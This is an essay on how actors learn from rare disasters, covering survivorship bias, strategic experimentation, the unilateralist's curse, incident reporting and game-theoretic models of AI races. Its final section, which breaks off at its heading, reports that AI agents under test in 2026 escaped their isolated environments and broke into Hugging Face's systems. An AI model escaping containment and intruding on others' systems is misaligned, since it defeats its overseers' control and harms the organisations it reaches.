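Most of the evidence about rare disasters comes from actors that survived. If 100 operators each have a 5% chance of a ruinous accident every year, about 36 of them remain after 20 years, none of which has had one. Someone who surveyed only these operators would count 720 years of operation without a ruinous accident and, by the rule of three, conclude that the risk was below about 0.4% a year. The survey leaves out every operator that had an accident, so the survivors' records would be just as clean if the true risk were 0.05%. Checking the survivors against a list of the original 100 would reveal the error.

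For a catastrophe that would have killed everyone, nobody could make such a list. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate the frequency of the worst natural disasters, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Let $P$ be the probability that such a disaster occurred at some time in the past, and $Q$ the probability that humans would still exist if it had. Among worlds in which humans exist, the share with the disaster in their past is

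$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, that share is only 9%. Ćirković and colleagues infer that estimates based on the historical record are too low, and that the error is larger for deadlier disasters.

Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record isn't biased in this way. An example shows why the correction is questionable. Suppose the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 20% a century, and humanity has survived ten centuries. Survival has a probability of about 90% at the lower risk and 11% at the higher one, so the probability of the lower risk should rise from 50% to about 89%. The reader's existence is part of the evidence, because there is much less likely to be anyone to read the record if the risk is high. This answers the objection that survival is no evidence because anyone who reads the record will find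 ten centuries of it, whatever the risk was.

The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The question is harder if the universe contains so many planets that some observers would survive whether the danger was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and therefore about whether survival in that case is evidence of low danger.

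Operators can usually avoid this dispute. The surveyor was going to find some clean records whatever the risk, so finding them was not evidence about the risk, though the number of survivors would have been. A single operator looking back on its own 20 years was not certain to survive them. It had a 36% chance of surviving if the annual risk was 5%, and a 99% chance if it was 0.05%. Its survival therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which is modest evidence but needs no correction for survivorship.

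## What actors learn from one another's incidents

An operator's own record is often too short to reveal a rare danger, but operators can pool their records. By the rule of three, ten operators with 300 clean runs each could lower the upper bound on their failure rate from 1% to 0.1% this way, as long as they face the same risk and the pool includes any operator that failed. Sharing results also speeds up learning after an incident. Five actors at the same level would need about four quiet periods to offset one incident, compared with about 19 for the single actor in the earlier example.

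How much an actor can learn from a rival's experience depends on how similar the two are. Suppose an actor with a uniform prior over thresholds from 0 to 100 has safely reached 40, so it puts the risk of the next 10 units at 17%. It then learns that a rival has safely reached 60. If the two share a threshold, the next 10 units are safe. If the actor had instead given even odds to a shared threshold, and otherwise considered the two thresholds unrelated, the rival's success raises the probability of a shared threshold to 62.5%. That leaves a 37.5% chance that the 17% risk still applies, so the overall risk falls to about 6%.

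### Waiting for someone else to go first

Now suppose that two firms at 40 know they share a threshold. Moving to 50 is worth 15 to each of them if it is safe, and a firm that crosses the threshold loses 100. There is no prize for being first. The firm that moves first can expect

$$\frac{5}{6}\times 15-\frac{1}{6}\times 100\approx -4.2$$

while a firm that waits, and follows only if the first is unharmed, can expect 5/6 × 15, or 12.5. Together they would gain 8.3 from a single test, but neither wants to run it. If the move were worth 24, either firm would make it if it were alone. With a rival present, each would still rather go second, because the follower expects 20 and the leader only 3.3.

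Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation. Each player chooses repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose average payoff is unknown, and sees the others' choices and results. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, identified two opposing effects. Information is a public good, so players are tempted to wait while others experiment. But a player may also experiment more now because good results would persuade the others to experiment later, which produces more information for everyone. In their model, the temptation to wait is stronger.

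The second effect can disappear. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003; final version 2005) models a risky option that eventually produces a breakthrough if it is good and never does if it is bad. Suppose the safe option pays 1 a year, a good risky option pays 2 a year on average, breakthroughs come once in ten years on average, and the discount rate is 10%. A lone player should give up when the probability that the option is good falls to 33%. Five players who cooperated would continue until it fell to 14%. But if all five follow the same strategy and each pursues its own interests, they stop at 33%, so in total they experiment no more than one player would. None of them has a reason to continue alone, because a player who has a breakthrough knows that the option is good and no longer needs the others' results.

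### When the news arrives as accidents

In Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015), players learn from failures rather than successes. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which is lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type. Airbus learned from several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, and went back to nickel–cadmium for its own A350.

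In the simplest version of the model, a good battery never fails, so one failure anywhere proves that the type is bad and everyone gives it up. Let $p$ be the probability that it is bad, $\lambda$ the failure rate of a bad battery, $h$ the cost of a failure, $s$ the yearly cost of the safe alternative and $r$ the discount rate. If $N$ firms all use the new battery until the first failure, the expected cost per firm, expressed as a yearly amount, is

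$$\frac{N\lambda}{r+N\lambda}\left(\frac{rh}{N}+s\right)p$$

Cooperating firms should use the new battery if this is less than $s$. The fraction in front allows for the time until the first failure. The brackets contain each firm's share of the cost of that failure and the cost of using the safe battery from then on.

Suppose a new battery may be bad, in which case it fails once in ten years on average and each failure costs 100. A safe battery costs 2 a year, and the discount rate is 10%. A lone firm should try the new battery if the chance that it is bad is below 33%. Two cooperating firms should try it below 43%, because they find out sooner and share the cost of finding out. Two firms that act separately but watch each other start using it below about 39%, but use it for their whole fleets only below 27%. Between those levels, each uses it for part of its fleet and leaves some of the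 testing to its rival.

When two firms watch each other, each year without a failure makes both more optimistic, so a firm that tests the battery can draw its rival into testing too. The two will therefore try a battery that a lone firm would reject, which did not happen when the news came as breakthroughs. Keller and Rady also found equilibria in which firms that wait while testing is costly end up worse off than the firm that tests.

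In that model, a single technology is either dangerous or not. Chen (2020), in *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, studies players who can gradually approach a shared, unknown threshold below which there is danger. For example, airlines might cut their maintenance budgets to save money without knowing the level at which aircraft become unsafe. If one airline has an accident just after cutting its budget from 32 to 31, it suffers the loss and leaves the market. The others then know that the threshold lies between 31 and 32, and can stay at 32.

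Chen finds that players move towards the threshold gradually and, if nobody has a breakdown, level off. More patient players end up going further, because they value the lasting savings more. With more players, each moves more slowly, as we would expect if each hopes that another will find the threshold first. Breakdowns become less frequent over time.

In Chen's model, the player who crosses the threshold bears the harm. Liski and Salanié contrast this with a model by Diekert (2017) in which crossing harms everyone. Shared harm changes the incentives because no player can safely wait while a rival takes the risk. Chen also considers an intermediate case in which crossing does some damage to the other players. Cautious players then give their rivals too little information and bold players expose them to too much harm, so the group may move too slowly or too fast, depending on which effect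 is larger.

### Why the most optimistic actor goes furthest

These models assume that all players hold the same belief. When beliefs differ, the actor with the highest estimate of the threshold tends to set the highest level tried. Suppose five actors independently estimate the same threshold, each correct on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be too high by about 11.6 on average, or by about 15.4 if there are ten actors.

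If the threshold is at 60 and each actor stops 10 short of its own estimate, a typical actor stops at 50. Each has a 16% chance of going past 60, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%. To bring the group's risk down to 16%, each would have to stop about 18 short. If the actors rely partly on the same data, their errors will be similar. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate's average excess falls from 11.6 to 8.2, but the whole group is more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

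*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem that arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some step on their own. If each acts on personal judgement, the step will be taken too often. The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

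If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives an example in which people's estimates of a step's value have normally distributed errors. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, somebody takes it about half the time when there are four people and 58% of the time when there are five, even though none of them is selfish or biased. A historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

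### Remedies for the unilateralist's curse

Actors can reduce their errors by sharing data and reasoning before anyone moves. In the threshold example, the average of the five estimates has an error of about 4.5, compared with 10 for each estimate alone. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that discussion takes time, that the actors may not know of each other, and that people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step, as when scientists consider publishing a method that could help someone make a weapon.

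An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It asks how good the step is likely to be if its own estimate is the highest in the group, because its decision matters only in that case. Suppose the step's possible values and the errors in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This works only if each actor knows roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. It must also know that the others are making the same correction, because one careful actor changes little if the rest ignore the curse.

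The third remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a rule that only the tallest person may act. In the five-person example, this would reduce the chance of taking the harmful step from 58% to 16%, because only one person's error would matter. A majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. But the tallest person may have poor judgement, and people are unlikely to accept such a rule, so Bostrom and colleagues prefer to rely on existing laws and institutions that prevent people from acting alone. Requiring unanimous consent would block too many good steps. If the step were good by one standard deviation, at least one of the five would wrongly veto it 58% of the time.

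Under the principle of conformity, each actor should become less likely to act alone, by whatever method suits the case. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. People who broke with a mistaken consensus may have done more good than reckless actors did harm. The objection is weaker for an irreversible step over a danger threshold, because a group that waits too long can still act later, but it is stronger where the group's caution rests on an error that only a test could reveal.

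### What a rival's decision reveals

Actors often see that a rival has proceeded but not the evidence behind its decision. Suppose an actor thinks a level is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its rival has run a private test that is right 80% of the time, and will proceed only if the test result is "safe". The rival is then four times as likely to proceed if the level is safe as if it is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2), so seeing it proceed lowers the actor's probability of danger from 50% to 20%.

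A rival's decision to proceed is much weaker evidence of safety if half of all rivals would proceed whatever their tests showed. A rival would then proceed 90% of the time if the level were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the decision lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 40%.

An actor that doesn't know about the bold rivals can become certain that a dangerous level is safe. Suppose the level is dangerous and 100 rivals decide independently, so that about 60 proceed and 40 hold back. An observer who thinks all of them follow their tests would expect 80 to proceed if the level were safe and 20 if it were dangerous. Sixty is closer to 80, and the observer would calculate that the evidence favours safety by about a trillion to one. The observer would also conclude that the level was safe if it really were, so the conclusion doesn't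 depend on whether the level is safe.

That example requires a large misjudgement of rivals. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) proves that a very small misjudgement can be enough when people learn repeatedly from each other's decisions. In the model, each person starts with one private signal, then repeatedly meets others at random and sees what they choose. Choices depend on both beliefs and personal type, such as attitude to risk. If everyone knows how common each type is, they all eventually learn the truth.

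Suppose instead that people slightly underestimate how bold others are, so that whatever everyone believes, one more person in a hundred proceeds than they expect. They take the extra boldness as a sign that others have seen good news, and become more optimistic. More people then proceed, because they have all become more optimistic, but the number is still higher than expected, so beliefs rise again. They can stop only where the expected and actual shares agree:

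$$\hat F(\theta^*(\hat\omega))=F(\theta^*(\hat\omega))$$

Here $\hat\omega$ is what everyone has come to believe, and $\theta^*(\hat\omega)$ is the type that is indifferent given that belief. $F$ gives the true share of people on one side of that type, and $\hat F$ gives the share that people expect. The equation does not include the true state of the world, so if only one belief satisfies it, everyone will end up certain of that belief, whether or not it is true.

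The result depends on people getting no new evidence except each other's choices. By contrast, Frick and colleagues note, a person who keeps receiving signals from the world but slightly misreads them ends up only slightly wrong. Actors near a danger threshold should therefore give more weight to rivals' test results and incidents than to rivals' decisions to proceed. Frick and colleagues also find that learning is less fragile when there are fewer possible answers, so asking whether the threshold lies above or below 50 may be safer than asking exactly where it is.

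### What silence means

A rival's lack of incidents is evidence of safety only if the rival was doing something risky. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies players who can see each other's breakdowns but not each other's actions. Players who see no breakdown cannot tell whether the technology is safe or the others have not started to use it.

Suppose a bad technology fails once in ten years on average, and a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its technology is bad. If a rival has used the technology for ten years without a failure, that probability falls to 27%. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival used it at all, the probability falls to 41%. Firms in the model start at different times, so their beliefs differ even though they all see the same public record. A firm that started early is more confident in the technology because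 it knows that at least one firm was testing it. Bonatti and Hörner show that players are better off when they can see each other's actions, since an early adopter's record without failures then encourages the others to begin.

Firms may also hide the incidents themselves. A firm that reports one may face lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals. Suppose incidents occur at the usual rates of 2% a period below the threshold and 10% above it, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is above it. If the rival reports every incident, 50 periods without a report should lower that estimate to about 0.4%. If it hides four incidents in five, the same 50 periods should lower the estimate only to 10%.

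Which incidents a firm hides matters even more. Suppose firms above the threshold have incidents in 10% of periods and hide nine in ten of them because they look alarming, while firms below it have incidents in 2% of periods and hide half. Both groups then report an incident in 1% of periods, so neither a report nor silence is evidence of which side of the threshold a firm is on.

### How aviation obtained more reports

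On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

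The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Reporting a mistake therefore protects the person who made it, whereas before the system it mainly exposed them. NASA has received well over a million reports, many about events that only one pilot would otherwise have known about. A single report can alert every airline that uses a chart or procedure that it is confusing.

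Airlines seem to learn from each other. In their study of US airlines, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines became safer after other airlines' accidents as well as their own. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs.

Gallagher's work on flood insurance gives a rough idea of how much weight people place on harm to others. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with flooded ones increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded communities did. This smaller response could be reasonable, because a flood in the next valley may be weak evidence about the risk from one's own river. If the communities had shared a single threshold, as Chen's players do, the response would have been much too small.

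### Reporting incidents with AI

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from the press. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harmful events and near misses. It had gathered more than 1,200 since November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 by the time she wrote. She warns that the database reflects what journalists choose to cover, so it contains too many striking events and probably too few mundane ones. It also doesn't count how often people used the systems without harm, so a rising number of entries does not show that the incident rate has risen.

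The entries contain little information about where a danger threshold might lie. Outsiders often cannot tell which model was involved in an incident, so they cannot compare its capabilities with those of other models. Hoffmann also found that harm had so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. A developer that wanted to know whether more capable models were becoming dangerous would have to isolate a small part of the database. Hoffmann argues that governments should treat comprehensive incident reporting as a critical policy tool.

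The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws define these incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, so developers can have many near misses they do not have to report.

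A report to a regulator also does not automatically reach other developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and provides for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. This protects trade secrets and may make developers more candid. But a rival about to move to the same level of capability would need to know soon what happened, at what level and with which safeguards, and it is unlikely to learn that in time from a yearly summary.

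## When competition keeps a revised belief from changing conduct

An actor can revise its estimate correctly after an incident and still have good reason to carry on as before. Suppose a further step brings an actor a benefit of 10, but also a loss of 100 if it crosses the danger threshold. An actor without rivals should take the step as long as the risk is below 10%. If an incident raises its estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%, the expected value of the step falls from 5 to −5, so the actor should stop.

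Now suppose the actor has a rival that faces the same threshold and is certain to take the step. If either crosses the threshold, both lose 100. At a risk of 15%, the actor's expected payoff is −15 if it stops and 10 − 15 = −5 if it goes ahead. Stopping gives up 10 without making anyone safer, and the same would be true at a risk of 5% or 50%.

Most actors are unsure what their rivals will do. Let $p$ be the risk that the step crosses the threshold, and $q$ the probability that the rival takes the step whatever the actor does. Stopping prevents the catastrophe only if the rival stops too, so the actor should stop if

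$$100\,p\,(1-q)>10$$

If the chance that the rival will go ahead is one in three, the actor should stop once the risk passes 15%. If the chance is one in two, the actor should stop once the risk passes 20%. If it is nine in ten, the actor should go ahead even when the step is almost certain to cross the threshold. Having several rivals makes the problem worse. With five rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of going ahead, the actor should stop only when the risk passes about 31%.

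If both actors put the risk at 15%, each gets 0 if both stop and −5 if both go ahead. Neither would want to go ahead alone, so both could safely stop if each trusted the other to do the same. At 5%, each would have gone ahead whatever the other did, so the incident has made joint restraint possible but has not brought it about.

A reward for being ahead can remove even the possibility of mutual restraint. If an actor that goes ahead alone also takes business worth 8 from its rival, its benefit is 18 and its expected loss is 15. It therefore expects to gain 3 and will go ahead even if it is sure that its rival will stop. The two can then rely on each other to stop only when the risk exceeds 18%.

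These results assume that a second actor at the same level adds no danger, which is true when both share a fixed threshold. If instead each actor's step has an independent 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, two steps carry a risk of about 28%, and an actor that stops reduces it to 15%. Stopping saves the actor almost 13 and means giving up 10, so it should stop even if its rival carries on. If the chance per step were 5%, stopping would save less than 5, and the actor should go ahead. The revised belief does change what the actor should do in this case, so "they will do it anyway" is a weaker excuse when the danger comes from separate accidents.

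### When a shared threshold makes rivals careful

When rivals would all lose by crossing a shared threshold, that risk can make them careful even without an agreement. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, models players who use a resource that renews fully each period but collapses if their total use in any one period exceeds a fixed, unknown level.

Diekert uses whale-watching as one example. Boat operators know that the whales tolerate the present number of trips, but more trips might drive them away. Suppose two firms share the trips equally, each trip earns 1 a season, and the firms value next season's income 10% less than this season's. Suppose also that the maximum number of trips the whales will tolerate is equally likely to be any number up to 100.

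If the firms now run 60 trips between them, a firm that adds one gains about 5.5, because it keeps all the income from the extra trip this season and, if the whales stay, half of it in later seasons. But it also takes a 1 in 40 risk of losing future income worth about 275. That expected loss of 6.9 is larger than the gain, so the firm should not add the trip. If the firms run only 40 trips, the risk is 1 in 60 and the future income is worth about 185. The expected loss is then 3.1, which is less than the gain, so the firm should add the trip.

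In this example, neither firm wants to add trips once the total has passed 55, and adding none is also best for them jointly. Starting from 40, they would go to about 57, although 53 would be better for them jointly. They go too far because a firm that adds trips keeps all the extra income in the first season but shares the risk with its rival. If the whales are still there afterwards, neither firm has reason to add more.

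Diekert finds that players like these take at most one step, so they update their beliefs about the threshold at most once. He compares them to people walking towards a cliff in the dark. After a safe step, they know that the ground under their feet is firm, but not how close the edge is. Since overshooting does no extra harm here, smaller steps would only delay the gains. The players also have more to lose after a safe step, so they have less reason to take another.

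Diekert contrasts his model with Rob's 1991 model, in which firms build capacity without knowing how large the market is. A firm that builds far too much loses a lot, so firms expand in stages. They also learn more slowly than would be best for everyone, because each would rather leave the experiments to others. Diekert's players, by contrast, experiment too boldly.

Caution and aggression can both be stable outcomes. If each whale-watching firm expects the other to run as many trips as possible, it will also expect the whales to leave whatever it does, so it might as well run as many trips as it can. In a worked example, Diekert finds that caution is still the better choice unless a player thinks the others are very likely to be aggressive. Restraint also depends on the players already having something valuable to lose, so a newcomer with no income from the whales would have less reason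 to hold back.

### How precisely rivals need to know the threshold

Uncertainty about the threshold can undermine restraint. Diekert cites a 2013 model by Barrett in which countries can usually form self-enforcing agreements to avoid catastrophic climate change if they know where the threshold lies, but not if they don't.

Suppose ten firms have a combined activity level of 100. Each can add up to 10 units, gaining 1 per unit, and every firm loses 20 if the total crosses the threshold. If they all know the threshold is at 100, a firm that added 10 units would gain 10 and lose 20, so it holds back as long as it expects the others to. If instead the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 150, a firm that adds 10 units while the others hold back has a 20% chance of crossing it. The firm's expected loss is 4, less than its gain of 10, so it goes ahead. The other nine reason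 in the same way, the total reaches 200, and every firm ends up 10 worse off than if all had held back.

In this example, the firms stop holding back once the range of possible thresholds is more than 20 units wide. If the ten firms acted as one, they would hold back for any range up to 200 units wide, because they would count the loss to all ten. Between those two widths, each firm expands although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

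An incident can therefore encourage restraint in two ways. First, it can show the firms that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they learn that each would lose 60 rather than 20, a firm that added 10 units would face an expected loss of 12, and restraint could hold even though the threshold might still be anywhere between 100 and 150.

An incident can also lead firms to stop expanding by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie. If investigators work out from an incident that the threshold lies between 120 and 130, the average estimate is still 125, so the firms have no reason to think it is closer than before. But they now know they can safely expand to 120. A firm that then used its remaining 8 units would have an 80% chance of losing 20, so each firm has good reason to stop there. An incident can instead widen the range by discrediting an earlier, more precise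 estimate. The firms may then become more worried but less able to rely on each other's restraint.

A narrow range for the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a firm that expects the others to expand will still expand too. Diekert describes a 2013 laboratory study by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to settle on the cautious outcome, although it would have been better for all of them. He points out that it is unclear whether they could talk to each other, which had proved crucial in other threshold experiments, including a 2012 one by Barrett and Dannenberg. The participants may have failed partly because they didn't know what the others would do, and a better estimate of the threshold would not have removed that uncertainty.

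### Models of technology races

In a technology race, the first to deploy may win most of the benefits, which makes restraint harder. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let $V$ be the value of the technology, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $\pi$ the probability that deployment is safe and $D$ the damage to each player if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

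$$\text{leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $V$ is 50, $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 80% and $D$ is 100. The leader's expected payoff is 10 and the follower's is −20. After a limited disaster, both players come to believe that $D$ is 300. The leader's expected payoff falls to −30 and the follower's to −60. Even the leader now expects to lose from deployment, but leading is still better than following by 30, as before. Tan concludes that a warning incident would not slow such a race by itself.

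A larger $D$ could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own safeguards are better than its rival's, though at most one of them can be right. Suppose each puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Each then believes that letting the rival go first adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. When $D$ triples, the expected loss from that extra risk rises from 5 to 15, and the advantage of leading grows from 35 to 45.

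Tan's argument is about incidents that change the estimate of the damage. An incident that shows the danger threshold to be closer than expected would instead lower $\pi$, which does not cancel out. If $\pi$ fell from 80% to 15%, the technology would have to be worth at least 67 for leading to be better, so neither player would deploy a technology worth 50. But the revision has to be very large to have this effect. If $\pi$ fell only to 50%, the technology would need to be worth just 20, and both players would still race.

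Tan thinks a warning incident could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. For example, they could require the leader to deposit a large sum that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. They could also make the winner share the gains. In the model, an equal split removes the incentive to go first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The follower in Tan's model assumes that its rival will deploy, whereas in this one both states can pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, pausing is the best choice for each, even if it is purely self-interested. If they think it would be less bad, both may prefer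 a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to pause. If they think it would be less bad still, they race, especially if they are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the perceived cost is rising. This evidence is indirect, because the model depends on what governments believe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

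*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when two rival states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. Both gain knowledge over time, and in each period they can wait, deploy the most capable version they can build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. In one example, the rivalry is fairly mild, with losing the race 30% as bad as a disaster. If the risk of deploying the most capable version is below about 17%, the only stable outcome is for both states to deploy it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind may hold back. Above 20%, both may wait until they are level and then deploy the weaker version.

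Raising the estimated risk from 5% to 15% would therefore change nothing in this example, but raising it from 15% to 21% could make both states delay deployment for a time. Conversely, if repairs after an incident cut the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would return to immediate deployment, and the overall chance of disaster could be higher than before the repairs. These figures describe the safest of the stable outcomes, so real rivals might do worse.

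A state that is behind in the race cuts corners if rivalry is intense and it is not far behind. If rivalry is moderate, or the state has little chance of winning, it does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. The same incident might therefore persuade the leader to wait but not its closest rival.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down, a question prompted by calls from the heads of AI companies that September. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

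If the hazard above the safety threshold is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms pace themselves, advancing no faster than the threshold once they have reached it. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose, for example, that both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race, and that safety advances at half their full speed, so profits grow by 2% a year if they pace themselves. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, pacing is better for both firms than racing when that hazard is more than 2% a year.

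In this model, a leader can make everyone safer by pausing, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. The pause lasts until either the safety threshold or the rival catches up. Firms can also respond to each other's progress immediately, so breaking away brings little advantage. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. An incident that raised the estimated hazard might therefore slow the firms more if it also led them to disclose what they were developing.

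In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises beyond it, so they would learn nothing from an incident. The threshold also rises over time, so waiting makes higher levels safe. An actor facing a fixed, unknown threshold gains no such benefit from waiting unless it uses the time to investigate or improve its safeguards.

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what a player achieves by holding back alone.

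| Model | What players know about the danger | What one player achieves by holding back alone | What happens if the danger seems greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diekert | The threshold is above the highest level tried | Lowers the risk for everyone | Players hold back if they already have enough to lose |
| Tan | The probability and cost of disaster | Nothing, because the rival deploys | A higher cost has no effect or speeds up the race |
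| Roussel and colleagues | The probability and cost of disaster | Lowers the risk but may lose the race | Both pause if the cost is high enough |
| Stafford and colleagues | The risk of each version | Gains time to learn but may lose the race | Nothing changes until the risk passes certain levels |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The position of a moving threshold and the hazard above it | Lowers the risk if that player is ahead | Racing gives way to pacing, with a range where either is possible |

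### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

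The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The difference between the 10% group and the others is weak evidence that the maximum risk affected choices, because the researchers added the 10% group later and it contained a much larger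 share of South Africans than the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other differences.

People may have had good reason to pay little attention to the maximum risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 points. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race and can expect about 99 points at a maximum risk of 90%, or about 103 at 60%. Under these rules, getting slightly ahead of a safe rival raised a player's expected score at all three risk levels.

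The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose unsafe development as after the rival chose safely. This fits the idea that people are less willing to hold back when they expect a rival to go ahead. It does not prove that the rival's move caused the participant's next choice, because both depend on the earlier course of the race.

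The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each person's first choice. In a simpler analysis, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers looked for the effect of being behind only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

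In the experiment, participants knew the risks exactly, and a setback hurt only the winner. The results therefore show how people respond to different known risks in a race, but not whether they would change their behavior after an incident that made a shared danger seem more likely.

### When bias and rivalry combine

None of the race models described here combines rivalry, biased beliefs and learning about a fixed, unknown threshold. Diekert's players compete and learn about such a threshold, but they interpret the evidence correctly and see any harm at once. Tan's players can overrate their own safeguards but do not learn where a threshold lies. The biased actor in Rabin and Schrag's model misreads evidence but has no rivals.

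Under the rule at the start of this section, the two problems could reinforce each other. Suppose an incident should raise an actor's estimate of the risk from 5% to 18%, but a biased actor explains away part of the evidence and arrives at only 12%. Without a rival, the bias would make no difference, because the actor should stop at any risk above 10%. If there is a one in three chance that a rival will go ahead, the actor should stop only above 15%. An unbiased actor would then stop, while the biased one would carry on. If the unbiased actor suspects that its rival is biased, it might put the chance that the rival will go ahead at one half instead. It should then stop only above 20%, so it carries on too, although each would have stopped alone.

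## A test case: AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running software, without a person directing each step. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published accounts with dates, so we can compare what people believed before the breach with what they said and did afterwards.

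### What happened

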